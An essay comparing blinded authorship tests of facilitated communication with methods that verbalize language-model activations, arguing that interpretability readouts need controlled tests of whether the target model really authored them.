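# Who Authors an Interpretability Readout? Lessons from the Blinded Tests of Facilitated Communication

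## Facilitated communication and the reading of model activations

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called the facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who types or points at letters. From the late 1980s, advocates presented it as a way for people who could not speak, many of them autistic, to say what they thought. Controlled tests in the 1990s showed that the facilitators were composing the messages without knowing it. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained AI models, now has similar tools in which one language model receives the internal state of another and describes it in English. Readers of these descriptions face the question of whose words they are, as parents and teachers did with the typed messages.

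### Origin and claims of facilitated communication

Rosemary Crossley developed FC in Melbourne in the 1970s while working at St Nicholas, an institution for people with multiple disabilities. Simpson and Myles (1995), in *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities*, trace the technique to her work with Anne McDonald, a young woman with cerebral palsy who could not walk, feed herself or communicate effectively. The staff believed McDonald had a profound intellectual disability. Crossley disagreed, and reported that McDonald could point to objects, and later to letters, when Crossley supported her index finger. McDonald left the institution in 1979, at 18, to live with Crossley.

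In 1986 the DEAL Communication Centre opened in Melbourne, and Crossley and her colleagues there used the technique with hundreds of people. Her doctoral thesis, *Breaking the Silence* (Crossley, 1997), describes FC as training in which the facilitator's support makes it easier to select items on a keyboard or letter board, exercises improve the person's hand use, and the goal is for the person to type alone. She distinguished it from co-active guidance, a more widely accepted method in which the student points at items that the helper has chosen. With FC, she wrote, students "make their own choices". She also found a precedent in a 1974 book by Rosalind Oppenheim, a teacher and the mother of an autistic boy. Oppenheim had noticed that some children's handwriting got much worse when she took her finger off the writing hand, and she was sure that her finger was not guiding the hand.

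Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, brought the technique to the United States after he saw Crossley's work in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ). It spread quickly, and Viadero (1992) reported in *Keyboard Helps Autistic Youths Find Their Voices, Advocates Say* that Biklen and his staff had trained more than 1,500 facilitators in two years. Biklen had by then written about 43 autistic children in the United States and said all but one had begun to type whole sentences.

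Biklen proposed that many autistic people have global apraxia, a disorder that prevents them from making the movements they intend, including speech, but leaves their understanding of language intact. If so, they would need only a steadying hand to communicate. According to Simpson and Myles, Biklen held that most severely impaired autistic people can read and write, and that after brief training they can discuss politics, economics, science and history. Bernard Rimland, director of the Autism Research Institute, was sympathetic to the method but told Viadero that he expected it to work for only 10 to 15 percent of autistic people.

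Viadero's article describes a facilitated session with Bernard, a 17-year-old who lived at a residential school for severely disabled children. Until recently he had communicated with three hand signs, and psychologists had measured his IQ at below 25. With his speech therapist's index finger under his wrist, he typed to a visitor: "MY NAME IMS DBERNARD HOPE I CBAN BE NOF SERVICE."

If Bernard wrote that sentence, the professionals who had assessed him over a dozen years had badly misjudged him, but if the therapist wrote it, it is evidence about the therapist. The printed letters, including the stray characters, are the same in both cases, so close reading cannot show who wrote them. The validity of FC therefore depends entirely on authorship. Even a moving or true message fails as communication if the facilitator composed it.

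The worry does not require any dishonesty, either. Marcia Smith, a psychologist who had tried the method with autistic adults and got gibberish, said in Education Week's *Helping Hands* (1992) that a facilitator's cues might be so subtle that "basically you're talking to yourself" through the other person. Who was writing the messages mattered because users and their families were relying on them for decisions about college or a new home, according to Frontline's television documentary *Prisoners of Silence*, and some messages accused relatives or carers of sexual abuse.

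The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association now tells its members not to use FC. Its 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, attributes the messages to the facilitator. Related practices survive as assisted spelling. *MAHA's treatments for autism* (Allen, 2026) reports on a campaign to have government agencies pay for training in assisted spelling, despite the doubts of the leading professional organisations. *The assisted spelling technique* (The Star, 2026) describes scientists as still unconvinced.

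### Activations and the methods for reading them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position using the lists at that position and earlier ones. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Because it draws on earlier positions, the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

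Even small models produce large amounts of activation data. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that interpretability researchers often use, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million unlabeled numbers.

Researchers have several ways to get something legible out of them. The model under study is the target model, and any statement about its internal state that an interpretability method produces is a readout. The main kinds are these:

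- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment.
- The logit lens, the best-known vocabulary projection, takes the step that the model normally applies after its last layer, the conversion into scores for tokens, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. The result is a ranking of words.
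- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each feature after looking at the passages in which it is most active.
- A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary sentences.

Verbalizers appeal to researchers because they can write anything a language model can write, while the other methods restrict what a readout can express. A probe covers only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders can only give weighted combinations of items from a fixed vocabulary.

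Researchers run the target model on some text and copy out an activation. They then write a prompt for the verbalizer that contains a placeholder token. At the placeholder's position, they either replace the existing numbers with the activation or add the activation to them. The verbalizer then generates text one token at a time, as it would after any other prompt. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target model, sometimes with further training. Researchers at Anthropic call one such verbalizer an activation oracle. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers passed its activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word?"

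Other verbalizers write a free description of an activation instead of answering a question about it. One is the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which is rewarded in training for descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The NLA described humorous verse, "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

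That looks like a plan detected in advance. But the same description, in equally confident prose, also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Interpretability researchers call this confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific claim that the source does not support.

The mention of a rabbit is also weaker evidence than it looks if we have only the description. The prompt contains a carrot and needs a rhyme for "grab it", and the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that was about to write the rhyme, so it might have produced "rabbit" with very little help from the activation. To get other evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target model's state. At sufficient strength, the intervention worked about half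 the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This is some evidence that the description had picked up something the target model uses, but there is no comparable evidence for the white jacket.

### The shared problem

In both facilitated communication and activation reading, the reader gets fluent language attributed to a source that cannot confirm it. Bernard could not say aloud whether the typed sentence was his, and an activation is only a list of numbers. In both cases, an intermediary could have produced the whole message alone. A speech therapist can spell a polite greeting without help from the boy whose wrist she holds, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph about a poem with or without an informative activation.

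The problem is therefore most serious for verbalizers, because the freedom of expression that makes them attractive also lets them answer without using the target model's activations. A probe returns only a score, so it has little capacity to invent anything. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that explanations from their own activation oracles may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target model's, whereas simple tools such as probes are more likely to extract only meaning that is already present.

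The comparison with FC is about the design of tests. It implies nothing about whether language models have thoughts, and it does not liken disabled people to machines. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the method for general readers, uses the word "thoughts" for what Claude's activations encode. The question of authorship is the same for readers who reject that word, because one can test whether a readout responds to the activations without deciding whether the model thinks.

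The two cases also differ in how they can be tested. A facilitator has hopes for the person beside her, and a test may distress them both. Researchers can test an activation any number of times by copying it, swapping it for another, or replacing it with noise, and running the verbalizer again on each version. The failure of FC shows that messages can be fluent and seem apt even when their supposed source contributed nothing, so the source's contribution needs to be tested separately. This failure is not evidence that activation readouts also fail.

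### Possible sources of a readout

A verbalizer ought to add privileged information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not from outside, for example by prompting it. By this standard, a description that merely repeats the input is of doubtful use, because the researcher already has the input. A readout might also faithfully report a fact that the target model has stored, but the fact would not be privileged if the model would have stated it when asked. Showing that the target model authored a readout therefore does not show that anyone needed to inspect the model's internal state to get the information.

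Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. An extended version of their example shows how many routes lead to the same answer. Suppose the target model reads a text about Alice, an analyst asks the verbalizer where she is from, and the analyst records "Ireland".

| Possible source | How "Ireland" could arise |
| --- | --- |
| The target model's state | The target model learned Alice's country during its training, and the activation at her name carries that fact. |
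| The verbalizer's own knowledge | The activation carries only the name. The verbalizer learned the country in its own training and fills it in. |
| The input text | The text mentions a childhood in Cork, and enough of it survives in the activation for the verbalizer to work out the rest. |
| The question asked | The analyst asks, "Is Alice Irish?", and the verbalizer tends to agree. |
| The verbalizer's training | "Ireland" was often the right answer in the training examples, and the verbalizer falls back on it when the activation is uninformative. |
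| The analyst | The verbalizer writes "a green island" and the analyst notes down "Ireland", or the analyst runs it ten times and keeps the one answer that fits. |

FC had counterparts to most of these. The disabled person corresponds to the target model and the facilitator to the verbalizer. The questions, the facilitator's training and the people who interpreted the typing could also shape the result.

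The table's rows can overlap in practice. Anthropic's researchers describe a case in which the answer comes partly from the target model and partly from the verbalizer. A target model may represent several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. A verbalizer that has learned to predict demographics could take those clues from the activation and draw the conclusion itself. Its answer would be correct about the user and would depend on the activation, but it would misdescribe what the target model had concluded.

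The analyst's part can be hard to notice because it may be part of the scoring rule. One example is Patchscopes, a verbalization method that needs no extra training when the target model and the verbalizer are the same. Li and colleagues explain that researchers usually insert the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, collect one output per layer, and count the method as correct if any output contains the answer. With a 32-layer verbalizer, the method has 32 chances at each question. This is a defensible way to test whether an answer can be recovered at all, but an analyst who does not already know the answer has no rule for choosing among the 32 outputs.

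A single readout can take its topic from the input text, its phrasing from the verbalizer's training, and perhaps one detail from the target model's state. To find out what the target model contributed, a researcher has to change that state while holding the other sources fixed, and see whether the words change.

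## How blinded tests identified the author of facilitated messages

In an ordinary session of facilitated communication (FC), the facilitator and the communicator (the disabled person who types or points) see the same room and hear the same questions. If a teacher holds up a ball and the pair type "ball", either of them could have supplied the word. In the University of Texas' *Chapter 20. Prisoners of Silence*, which uses FC as a lesson in experimental method, Craig Pease and James Bull describe this difficulty as a correlation, because whatever the child sees, the facilitator usually sees too. An experimenter can break the correlation by controlling what each person sees or hears.

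Researchers in the early 1990s used several methods to test who wrote facilitated messages. Hiding the answer from the facilitator shows whether the message reflects what the communicator knows. Giving the facilitator a different answer can also show whose knowledge the message reflects.

### Hiding the item from the facilitator

In the simplest message-passing test, the facilitator leaves the room while the experimenter shows the communicator an object. The facilitator then returns, and the pair type what the object was. Szempruch and Jacobson (1993) ran this test with 23 adults with severe or profound intellectual disabilities, in two sessions of three trials each, according to Simpson and Myles's survey of early studies. If everyone completed every trial, they had 138 chances to name an object. *Controlled Studies*, a list of FC experiments compiled by critics of the method, adds that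 the six facilitators were trained mainly through Syracuse University and that no participant identified a single object.

Because the facilitator was elsewhere, she could not have glimpsed or overheard the answer. But the communicator had to remember the object until the facilitator returned and then find the word for it, so forgetting might explain a failure. The test also does not show who produced the wrong answers.

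Experimenters can also test facilitation with events instead of objects. Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994; abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club) asked seven students about an activity they had just finished and varied what the facilitator knew about it. They found that all four facilitators guided the messages to a large degree. One student did produce validated messages on two trials, which is rare under controlled conditions. *Controlled Studies* reports that when the researchers retested one of the seven students in 1996, the student produced no validated messages through facilitation but scored 100 percent with a picture-exchange system.

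Message passing needs very little equipment. In *Has FC changed since the early 1990s?*, a former facilitator recalls that the test she took with her own student used a file folder, some pictures, a key, and a list of questions that the student could probably answer but she could not. The test took two or three hours in a room the student knew.

With a screen or headphones, the facilitator can stay in place, and the communicator can look at the item while typing instead of having to remember it. Eberlin, McConnachie, Ibel and Volpe (1993) blocked both sight and sound in a study of 21 people with autism. They measured each person's abilities without FC, tested everyone with a screened facilitator, gave them 20 hours of FC training, and then repeated the screened test. Some facilitators reported newfound abilities in participants during training, according to the abstract in SUNY Cortland's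 *Abstracts*, but no participant showed unexpected literacy in either screened test.

Regal, Rooney and Wandas (1994) tested five facilitators and 19 participants with cards that varied in shape, colour and number, while an experimenter monitored the room. There were so few possible answers that guessing would produce some correct ones, so the pairs' scores had to be compared with the score expected by chance. *Controlled Studies* reports that the pairs scored at chance level, although the facilitators had been confident in the method.

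Facilitators can also guess when the range of answers is wider. In a study of four people by Cabay (1994), described in the same list, 95 percent of answers were correct when the facilitator knew the item. When the facilitator knew only the pool of possible items, 19 percent were still correct. A careful experimenter therefore hides the pool as well as the item.

If an experimenter has closed all these gaps and the pair still type nothing correct, the communicator may never have been the author. But a communicator who normally does write the messages might also fail because of nerves, the odd apparatus, or trouble finding a word on demand. Defenders of FC have offered all three explanations, and simple blinding cannot rule them out.

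### Giving both people the same item

One remedy is to add matched trials, in which both people receive the same item with the screen or headphones still in place. If the pair succeed on these, neither the apparatus nor the vocabulary explains their failures on the blinded trials. Matched trials alone don't show who wrote the answer, because both people know it, but they provide a baseline for judging the blinded trials.

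An Australian case in Simpson and Myles's article shows why the baseline matters. A 29-year-old woman twice had to leave her home after her family was accused of sexual abuse in facilitated messages. The Phillip Institute set out to test who was writing the messages.

Staff at the centre she attended prepared 40 questions whose answers they believed she knew. Her usual facilitator recorded the questions and supported her hand as she answered them under four conditions.

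| What the two people heard | Correct answers out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| The same question, aloud | 8 or 9 |
| The same question, through earphones | 4 |
| Different questions, through earphones | 0 to the woman's questions, 4 to the facilitator's |
| The woman heard the question, the facilitator heard music | 0 |

The earphones alone cut the score by about half, even though both people heard the same question, so comparing the music condition with ordinary typing would have exaggerated the effect of blinding. The fair baseline is the four correct answers the pair gave when they heard the same question through earphones. When the questions differed, they again gave four correct answers, but all four were to questions that only the facilitator had heard. The test involved one woman and a handful of questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the pattern is hard to explain if the woman,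 rather than her facilitator, was the author.

### Giving each person a different item

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) ran the best-known mismatched trials with people with autism and the staff who facilitated for them at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article by a critic of FC, quotes their paper. Staff at the centre had become interested in FC in 1991, and 25 people there were using it by the time of the study. The researchers began the study "with every expectation that it would provide at least some objective evidence" of valid communication.

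They chose the 12 most competent communicators in the programme, aged 16 to 30, and nine facilitators who believed firmly in the method. All 12 had convinced their facilitators that they could reliably type at least single words, and nine reportedly typed full sentences or held extended conversations. On each trial the communicator had to name or describe a picture of a familiar object, under one of three conditions:

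- Assisted typing, with the picture hidden from the facilitator.
- Unassisted typing, in which the facilitator could give verbal encouragement but no physical support.
- Assisted typing with a picture for each person, sometimes the same picture and sometimes a different one.

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) used a T-shaped screen to show the facilitator and communicator different pictures. The two could still see each other and the keyboard. Apart from the screen itself, the only difference was that neither knew which picture the other saw.

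Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the answers and found no clear correct response to the communicator's picture in 180 trials. That count must exclude the trials with identical pictures, because the pairs did type correct names on those. On the mismatched trials, the only pictures named correctly were ones the facilitator had seen. The communicators could not do the task unassisted either. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining what was typed.

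When the facilitator and communicator saw different pictures and the typed answer correctly named one of them, it named the facilitator's. Popular accounts sometimes overstate this result. An article in Scientific American describes the typing as "always and only what the facilitator saw", but some of it was unintelligible, and some consisted of correctly spelled words unrelated to the communicator's picture, such as a facilitator's guesses.

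Experimenters can also mislead the facilitator by telling them something false. This allows mismatched trials when there is nothing to put behind a screen, such as when the pair are typing about something the communicator did earlier. Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven participants with five facilitators and compared trials in which the facilitator had true, false or no information. The pairs already knew each other and worked in a natural setting, and the researchers ended sessions when a participant seemed anxious. According to *Controlled Studies*, the researchers found no valid communication and concluded that the facilitators controlled the typing.

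### Why the facilitator's item is stronger evidence than a wrong answer

An invented example shows the advantage of mismatched trials. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials with a new pair of pictures each time, showing, for example, a spoon to the communicator and a horse to the facilitator. Assume that a sole author types the name of their picture in 64 trials and nonsense in the other 36. For joint authorship, assume that the name of each person's picture appears in 40 percent of trials, independently of the other's. Both names then appear in 16 trials (0.4 × 0.4), and neither appears in 36 (0.6 × 0.6).

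There is one more possibility to include. The communicator might be the usual author but be unable to perform in this test, while the facilitator adds nothing. The expected counts are:

| The answer contains | Communicator is the author | Facilitator is the author | Both contribute | Communicator is the usual author but cannot perform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the communicator's item | 64 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
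| Only the facilitator's item | 0 | 64 | 24 | 0 |
| Both items | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Neither item | 36 | 36 | 36 | 100 |

In a simple blinded trial, the facilitator sees no picture. If the facilitator is the author, the communicator's item should never appear, except by a lucky guess. It should also never appear if the communicator is the author but cannot perform, so a score of zero fits both explanations equally well. The mismatched version distinguishes them, because 64 answers should name the facilitator's picture if the facilitator is the author, and none should if the communicator is the author but cannot perform.

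The same reasoning applies to a single answer. We assume that the facilitator's word would appear by coincidence in one trial out of 100 even if the facilitator had no influence. An answer of "horse" is then 64 times as probable if the facilitator is the author as it is if the communicator is. A nonsense answer is about equally probable in either case, so it isn't evidence for either author.

In mismatched trials, the facilitator has something definite to type, so she might override a communicator who could otherwise have answered correctly. Ordinary blinded trials avoid this problem because the facilitator has no competing item. Wheeler and colleagues ran both kinds, and no typed answer matched the communicator's picture in either.

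A researcher can set up the same conflict for a verbalizer by giving it an activation from one text and a prompt that suggests a different one.

### Testing every user in two Finnish schools

Most of these studies used selected participants, which left open the possibility that FC might work for other people. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tested all the regular users they could find in one Finnish city of about 200,000 people. They found 11 children aged 7 to 15, in two schools, who had used FC for one to three years. Based on the facilitated messages, school staff believed that six of the children had normal or superior intelligence. As facilitators, the schools chose the 11 classroom assistants they considered most successful.

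The schools' speech therapist, who already knew the children, ran the sessions. She held papers out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes, and used no screens. Eight children completed all six tasks. The table gives the results of the five tasks that involved facilitation.

| Task | What the facilitator had | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming unfamiliar objects | The same object | 33 of 36 |
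| Naming mostly familiar objects | Nothing | 1 of 41 |
| Naming familiar objects again | The same object | 30 of 36 |
| Naming pictures | Different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | A loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Reading words | The same words | 18 of 28 |
| Reading words | Different words | 2 of 72 |
| Writing the child's own name | No view of the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

Altogether, 81 of 100 answers were correct when the facilitator was given the item, compared with 3 of 190 when the facilitator was not given it or could not see the keyboard. The pairs failed to name a ball or a watch in the blinded trials but named the same objects easily once the facilitator could see them, so the difficulty of the items does not explain the gap.

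The reading task comes closest to the invented example. On the 72 mismatched trials, the facilitator's word appeared 35 times and the child's word twice. If the children had been contributing as much as the facilitators, their words should have appeared about as often. Most of the remaining answers were nonsense. The facilitator's word appeared less often on mismatched trials (49 percent) than the shared word did on matched trials (64 percent), but with so few trials that difference could easily be chance.

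The picture-describing task could have revealed joint authorship. For a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, the facilitator received only the word "sleeps". If the child had added the rabbit, the answer would have counted as correct. Instead the pairs typed answers such as "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". Nobody mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The facilitators seem to have built an ordinary scene around the one word they had, and the detail in these sentences gave no sign that anything was wrong.

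The three correct answers in the blinded trials are weak evidence that the children wrote the messages. One was "pocket knife". The facilitator had seen a pocket knife in earlier tests, and the pair had typed the same answer just before, when the child was looking at a ball. The other two were the common words "boy", which appeared in an otherwise wrong answer, and "watch". Both came from children who could not point to letters when asked. Saloviita and colleagues suggest coincidence or a facilitator opening her eyes as possible explanations.

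In the name-writing task, the facilitator knew the answer but could not see the keys. No child wrote their name correctly. One boy, who could write his name with a pen, produced "gåujy", which contained none of the five letters in his name. The therapist then quietly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank side. Correct spelling depended on the facilitator seeing the keys, regardless of who knew the name.

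In the sixth task, the children pointed without any help. Eight of ten could point to every picture on request, but only two could pick out letters and numbers. Those two could also write short words unaided, and facilitation made their writing worse. One girl had described a picture with a facilitator as "ollo illoillo oppi". By herself, she typed "nallesyö hunajaa" ("teddy eats honey", with a missing space) about the same picture. She knew what was in the picture and could spell it, but the facilitated text didn't show this. A failed readout is therefore not evidence that its supposed source lacks the knowledge.

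Closed eyes are a less secure barrier than a screen, and the researchers did not record how closely the therapist followed the protocol. But peeking would have raised the blinded scores, so it cannot explain why they were so low. Most of the scorers knew which condition each answer came from, but an independent scorer who did not know agreed with them on 99 percent of a sample.

### The systematic reviews

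The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, which deals with aids for people who have difficulty speaking, set up a committee to gather the evidence on authorship. The committee's review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (Schlosser et al., 2014), sorted the literature into experiments on authorship, quantitative descriptions of the typed messages, qualitative studies and anecdotal reports. The reviewers used only the experiments to decide who was writing. They did not count studies of the messages' vocabulary or style, some of which favour FC, because those studies had not first established that the communicator wrote the text. The reviewers found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that the technique has no validity.

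Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues updated that search in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (2018). They screened 134 papers and included 18, of which three were qualitative studies and 15 were commentaries. None tested authorship. The review therefore found no peer-reviewed experiment in English that would overturn the earlier ones, but it adds no independent confirmation that facilitators write the messages.

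Newer forms of assisted spelling have had less scrutiny. A critic of FC writes in *Analysis of Who's Doing the Pointing* that the last reliably controlled authorship study they know of dates from 2014. Two of the newer methods, Spelling to Communicate and the Rapid Prompting Method, rely more on spoken cues and hand signals than on touch. The critic would like to see how practitioners of both methods perform under the blind conditions of the earlier studies.

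## Why facilitators believed the messages, and the objections to blind testing

In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was facilitating for Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old who could not speak, when the typed messages accused Wheaton's parents of sexual abuse. Boynton and Wheaton then took the blind test with the file folder and the key. The results showed that Boynton had been choosing the words, and she soon gave up the method. She writes in *Has FC changed since the early 1990s?* that none of Wheaton's other facilitators took such a test.

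Boynton had sincerely believed that the messages were Wheaton's. In *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (The Daily Orange, 2016), she explains that a facilitator is busy holding a conversation and checking whether the other person is looking at the keyboard, so "you lose sight of what's happening with your hand". With practice the movements become fluid, which feels like success. Her two-day training consisted mostly of lectures, and she practised on other people at the workshop, never on anyone who could not speak.

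### How a facilitator can write without noticing

The usual explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which thinking about a movement produces a small version of it without any intention to move. It also explains why the pointer on a Ouija board seems to move by itself.

A facilitator can spell a sentence through small movements because she needs to influence only one letter at a time. Suppose she asks a boy what he did at the weekend and half expects him to say he went swimming. His finger drifts over the keyboard, and her hand resists a little less near the S. Once S and W are on the screen, she has a much better idea of what comes next, so her hand gives way more easily near the I. Each letter that fits also strengthens her belief that the boy is typing. Language models build sentences in a similar way, since each token they write narrows what can plausibly follow.

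*What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing* describes in detail a 1997 study of a girl called J and her mother, in which Emiko Kezuka measured the forces involved. (Critics of FC run the website that carries this article and the *Controlled Studies* list.) J had used a technique much like FC for more than six years and had apparently produced poetry, essays and text in a foreign language. She could press the keys alone but had never typed a message alone.

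Kezuka had J and her mother play a game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. In some trials, a rod or ribbon connected J's little finger to her mother's hand so Kezuka could measure the force between them. The answers were correct when the mother could see the card. If J's finger went past the right key, the force on the rod held it back or pulled it towards the key. In slow-motion video, J made several quick movements above the keyboard before pressing a key, apparently waiting for a slight change in pressure.

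J was therefore moving, and her mother could feel it, but her mother chose the letters. Kezuka got similar results with pairs of non-disabled people, some of whom said their hand felt heavy when it passed the correct answer. Most of the detail comes from one mother and daughter using unusual equipment, but the findings show how a facilitator can feel real movement from the other person and still be the author.

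Burgess, Kirsch, Shane and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, tested whether beginners would make the same mistake. They taught FC to 40 college students with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a woman who worked for the researchers but had been introduced as disabled and unable to speak. All 40 credited responses at least partly to her, and most credited her with everything. Yet 89 percent produced responses that matched information the researchers had given them, most of which she did not know. Students who responded more strongly in a standard ideomotor test with a pendulum also tended to respond more strongly when facilitating. Telling students about the controversy over FC made no difference.

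In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow separated two things a facilitator does, producing an answer and crediting it to someone else. In their first two experiments, students sat alone and tried to answer yes/no questions at random. In the other three, each student tried to sense the answers of a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers and heard no questions.

| Experiment | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct | Influence credited to the partner |
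| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Answer at random (64 students) | 82% | 54% | No partner |
| 2. Answer at random, some with a $50 prize for randomness (60) | 65% | 54% | No partner |
| 3. Sense the partner's finger movements (19) | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| 4. The same, after a video for or against FC (66) | 82% | 51% | 41% after the favourable video, 24% after the critical one |
| 5. Sense the answers with or without touch (70) | 92% with touch, 94% without | 55% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

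The students could not keep their knowledge out of their answers, even when they were supposed to press keys at random. The prize did not help, although students who were offered it overestimated how random their answers had been. When students worked with a partner who contributed nothing, they credited the partner with about a third of the influence.

Belief affected whom students credited with the answers, but not how often the answers were correct. Students who had seen the favourable video were more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they answered. Students' scores also did not correlate with how much influence they credited to the partner. A facilitator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone else is answering.

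These experiments have limits. Pressing "yes" or "no" is much simpler than writing a paragraph, and the students had some awareness of what they were doing. In the first experiment they estimated that 70 percent of their answers were correct, and 74 percent were. Wegner and colleagues also doubted that ideomotor movements, which tend to be small and brief, could account for long messages. They suggested that facilitators act in the ordinary way but misjudge who is acting, because the other person seems a plausible source. They disagree with Burgess and colleagues about the psychology, but in both accounts the content comes from the facilitator.

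### Informal evidence of authorship

Boynton had tried to check her own influence on the messages, but her checks did not reveal that she was the author. The NESS's *Facilitated Communication Persists Despite Scientific Criticism* (2012), a sceptic's article, quotes her description of her guidelines. She looked for spelling and grammar mistakes that might be the girl's own, and for turns of phrase that suited the girl's outlook. She also compared the messages with the girl's behaviour and tried to press as lightly as possible.

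Facilitators found distinctive spelling and style convincing because these seemed to belong to a particular person. But a facilitator who knows someone well has an idea of how that person would sound, and can write in that voice without meaning to. Typing mistakes are no better as evidence, since a distracted facilitator guiding someone else's finger will also hit wrong keys. To test authorship by style, researchers would need samples they knew the disabled person had written alone, and for many FC users no such samples exist.

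Facts the facilitator did not know would be much better evidence, if one could be sure she did not know them. Sheehan and Matuozzi (1996) judged that about 10 percent of the information in their participants' messages had been unknown to the facilitators. Outside a controlled test, though, the facilitator might have overheard the fact, forgotten being told it, or guessed it. If a pair types 300 statements in a year about things the facilitator does not know, and each has a 3 percent chance of being right by luck, about nine will be right. A family will remember those nine better than the misses, especially if nobody wrote the misses down.

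Bernard Rimland, an autism researcher who had expected FC to work for a minority, thought it should be checked. Education Week quotes him suggesting that children get chances to report things the facilitator doesn't know, such as what they did at the weekend. This is essentially a message-passing test if someone controls what the facilitator knows and counts the failures.

Agreement between facilitators can mislead in a less obvious way, because it is informative only if the facilitators have different information. If two people facilitate for the same boy and both get messages about his love of trains, the boy may not be the source. Both facilitators may have met his parents, read his file or seen his earlier messages. Even facilitators who have never met share general knowledge. In the third experiment by Wegner and colleagues, students got 87 percent of the easy questions right on behalf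 of a partner who heard none of them. If their errors were independent, two such students would give the same answer about 77 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13²) without any help from the partner.

Kezuka's measurements suggest that a facilitator can steer with very little force. James Todd, a psychologist and critic of FC who has attended its training workshops, told The Daily Orange that the parents who say they can't make it work are the ones who only hold the hand back, as the official description requires.

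### False allegations of abuse

The mistake did the most damage when messages accused someone of a crime. Slate (2015) reports that the messages Boynton produced led to false charges of sexual assault against Wheaton's parents.

Boynton has offered an explanation of why accusations of abuse were common. Facilitators knew that disabled children are at high risk of abuse (about four times the usual risk, according to a study from 2000). Their trainers also told them that the people they worked with were trusting them for help in speaking out. A facilitator could come to feel that she was the only person the child trusted, and start to wonder what the child was hiding. When her own suspicion appeared on the screen, she reacted to it as news from the child.

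Even if a blind test shows that a facilitator wrote an accusation, the child may still have been abused, so investigators have to look for other evidence. But they can't treat the typed words as the child's testimony. A method that replaces the child's words with someone else's suspicions doesn't help a child who really is being abused.

### Objections to blind testing

Defenders of FC argue that blind testing itself causes people to fail. They cite nerves, trouble finding words, and distrust, since a person may resent having to prove that they can think. In *Falsified Incompetence and Other Lies the Positivists Told Me*, Williams quotes Adam Wolfond, who types to communicate, on thinking "all the time about having to prove myself".

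Williams also objects that hiding the picture from the facilitator cuts her off from the exchange and stops her from helping in the usual way. Besides steadying a hand, Williams argues, facilitators help the person stay calm and focus on typing. Williams adds that success rates were much higher in studies that allowed practice and preserved the relationship between the pair.

Anxiety, word-finding difficulty or distrust could explain why a pair got everything wrong in a single blinded session. Testers addressed these objections partly by using familiar rooms and regular facilitators, and they could also let participants choose from a list instead of recalling a word. But none of the three explains why, in mismatched trials, the typed answer often named what only the facilitator had seen.

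Williams's point about the relationship may describe how some people work best. But if facilitation works only when the facilitator already knows the answer, the facilitator can't learn anything new from it, and nobody should rely on it to find out about a person's wishes, pain or history.

The defenders are right that a failed test does not show incompetence. In the study by Saloviita and colleagues, for example, two pupils wrote better unaided. In *Facilitated spelling* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), Emily Willingham cites research suggesting that about a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can express. That is a good reason to look for other ways for them to communicate, but it does not show that they wrote the facilitated messages.

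### Studies with positive results

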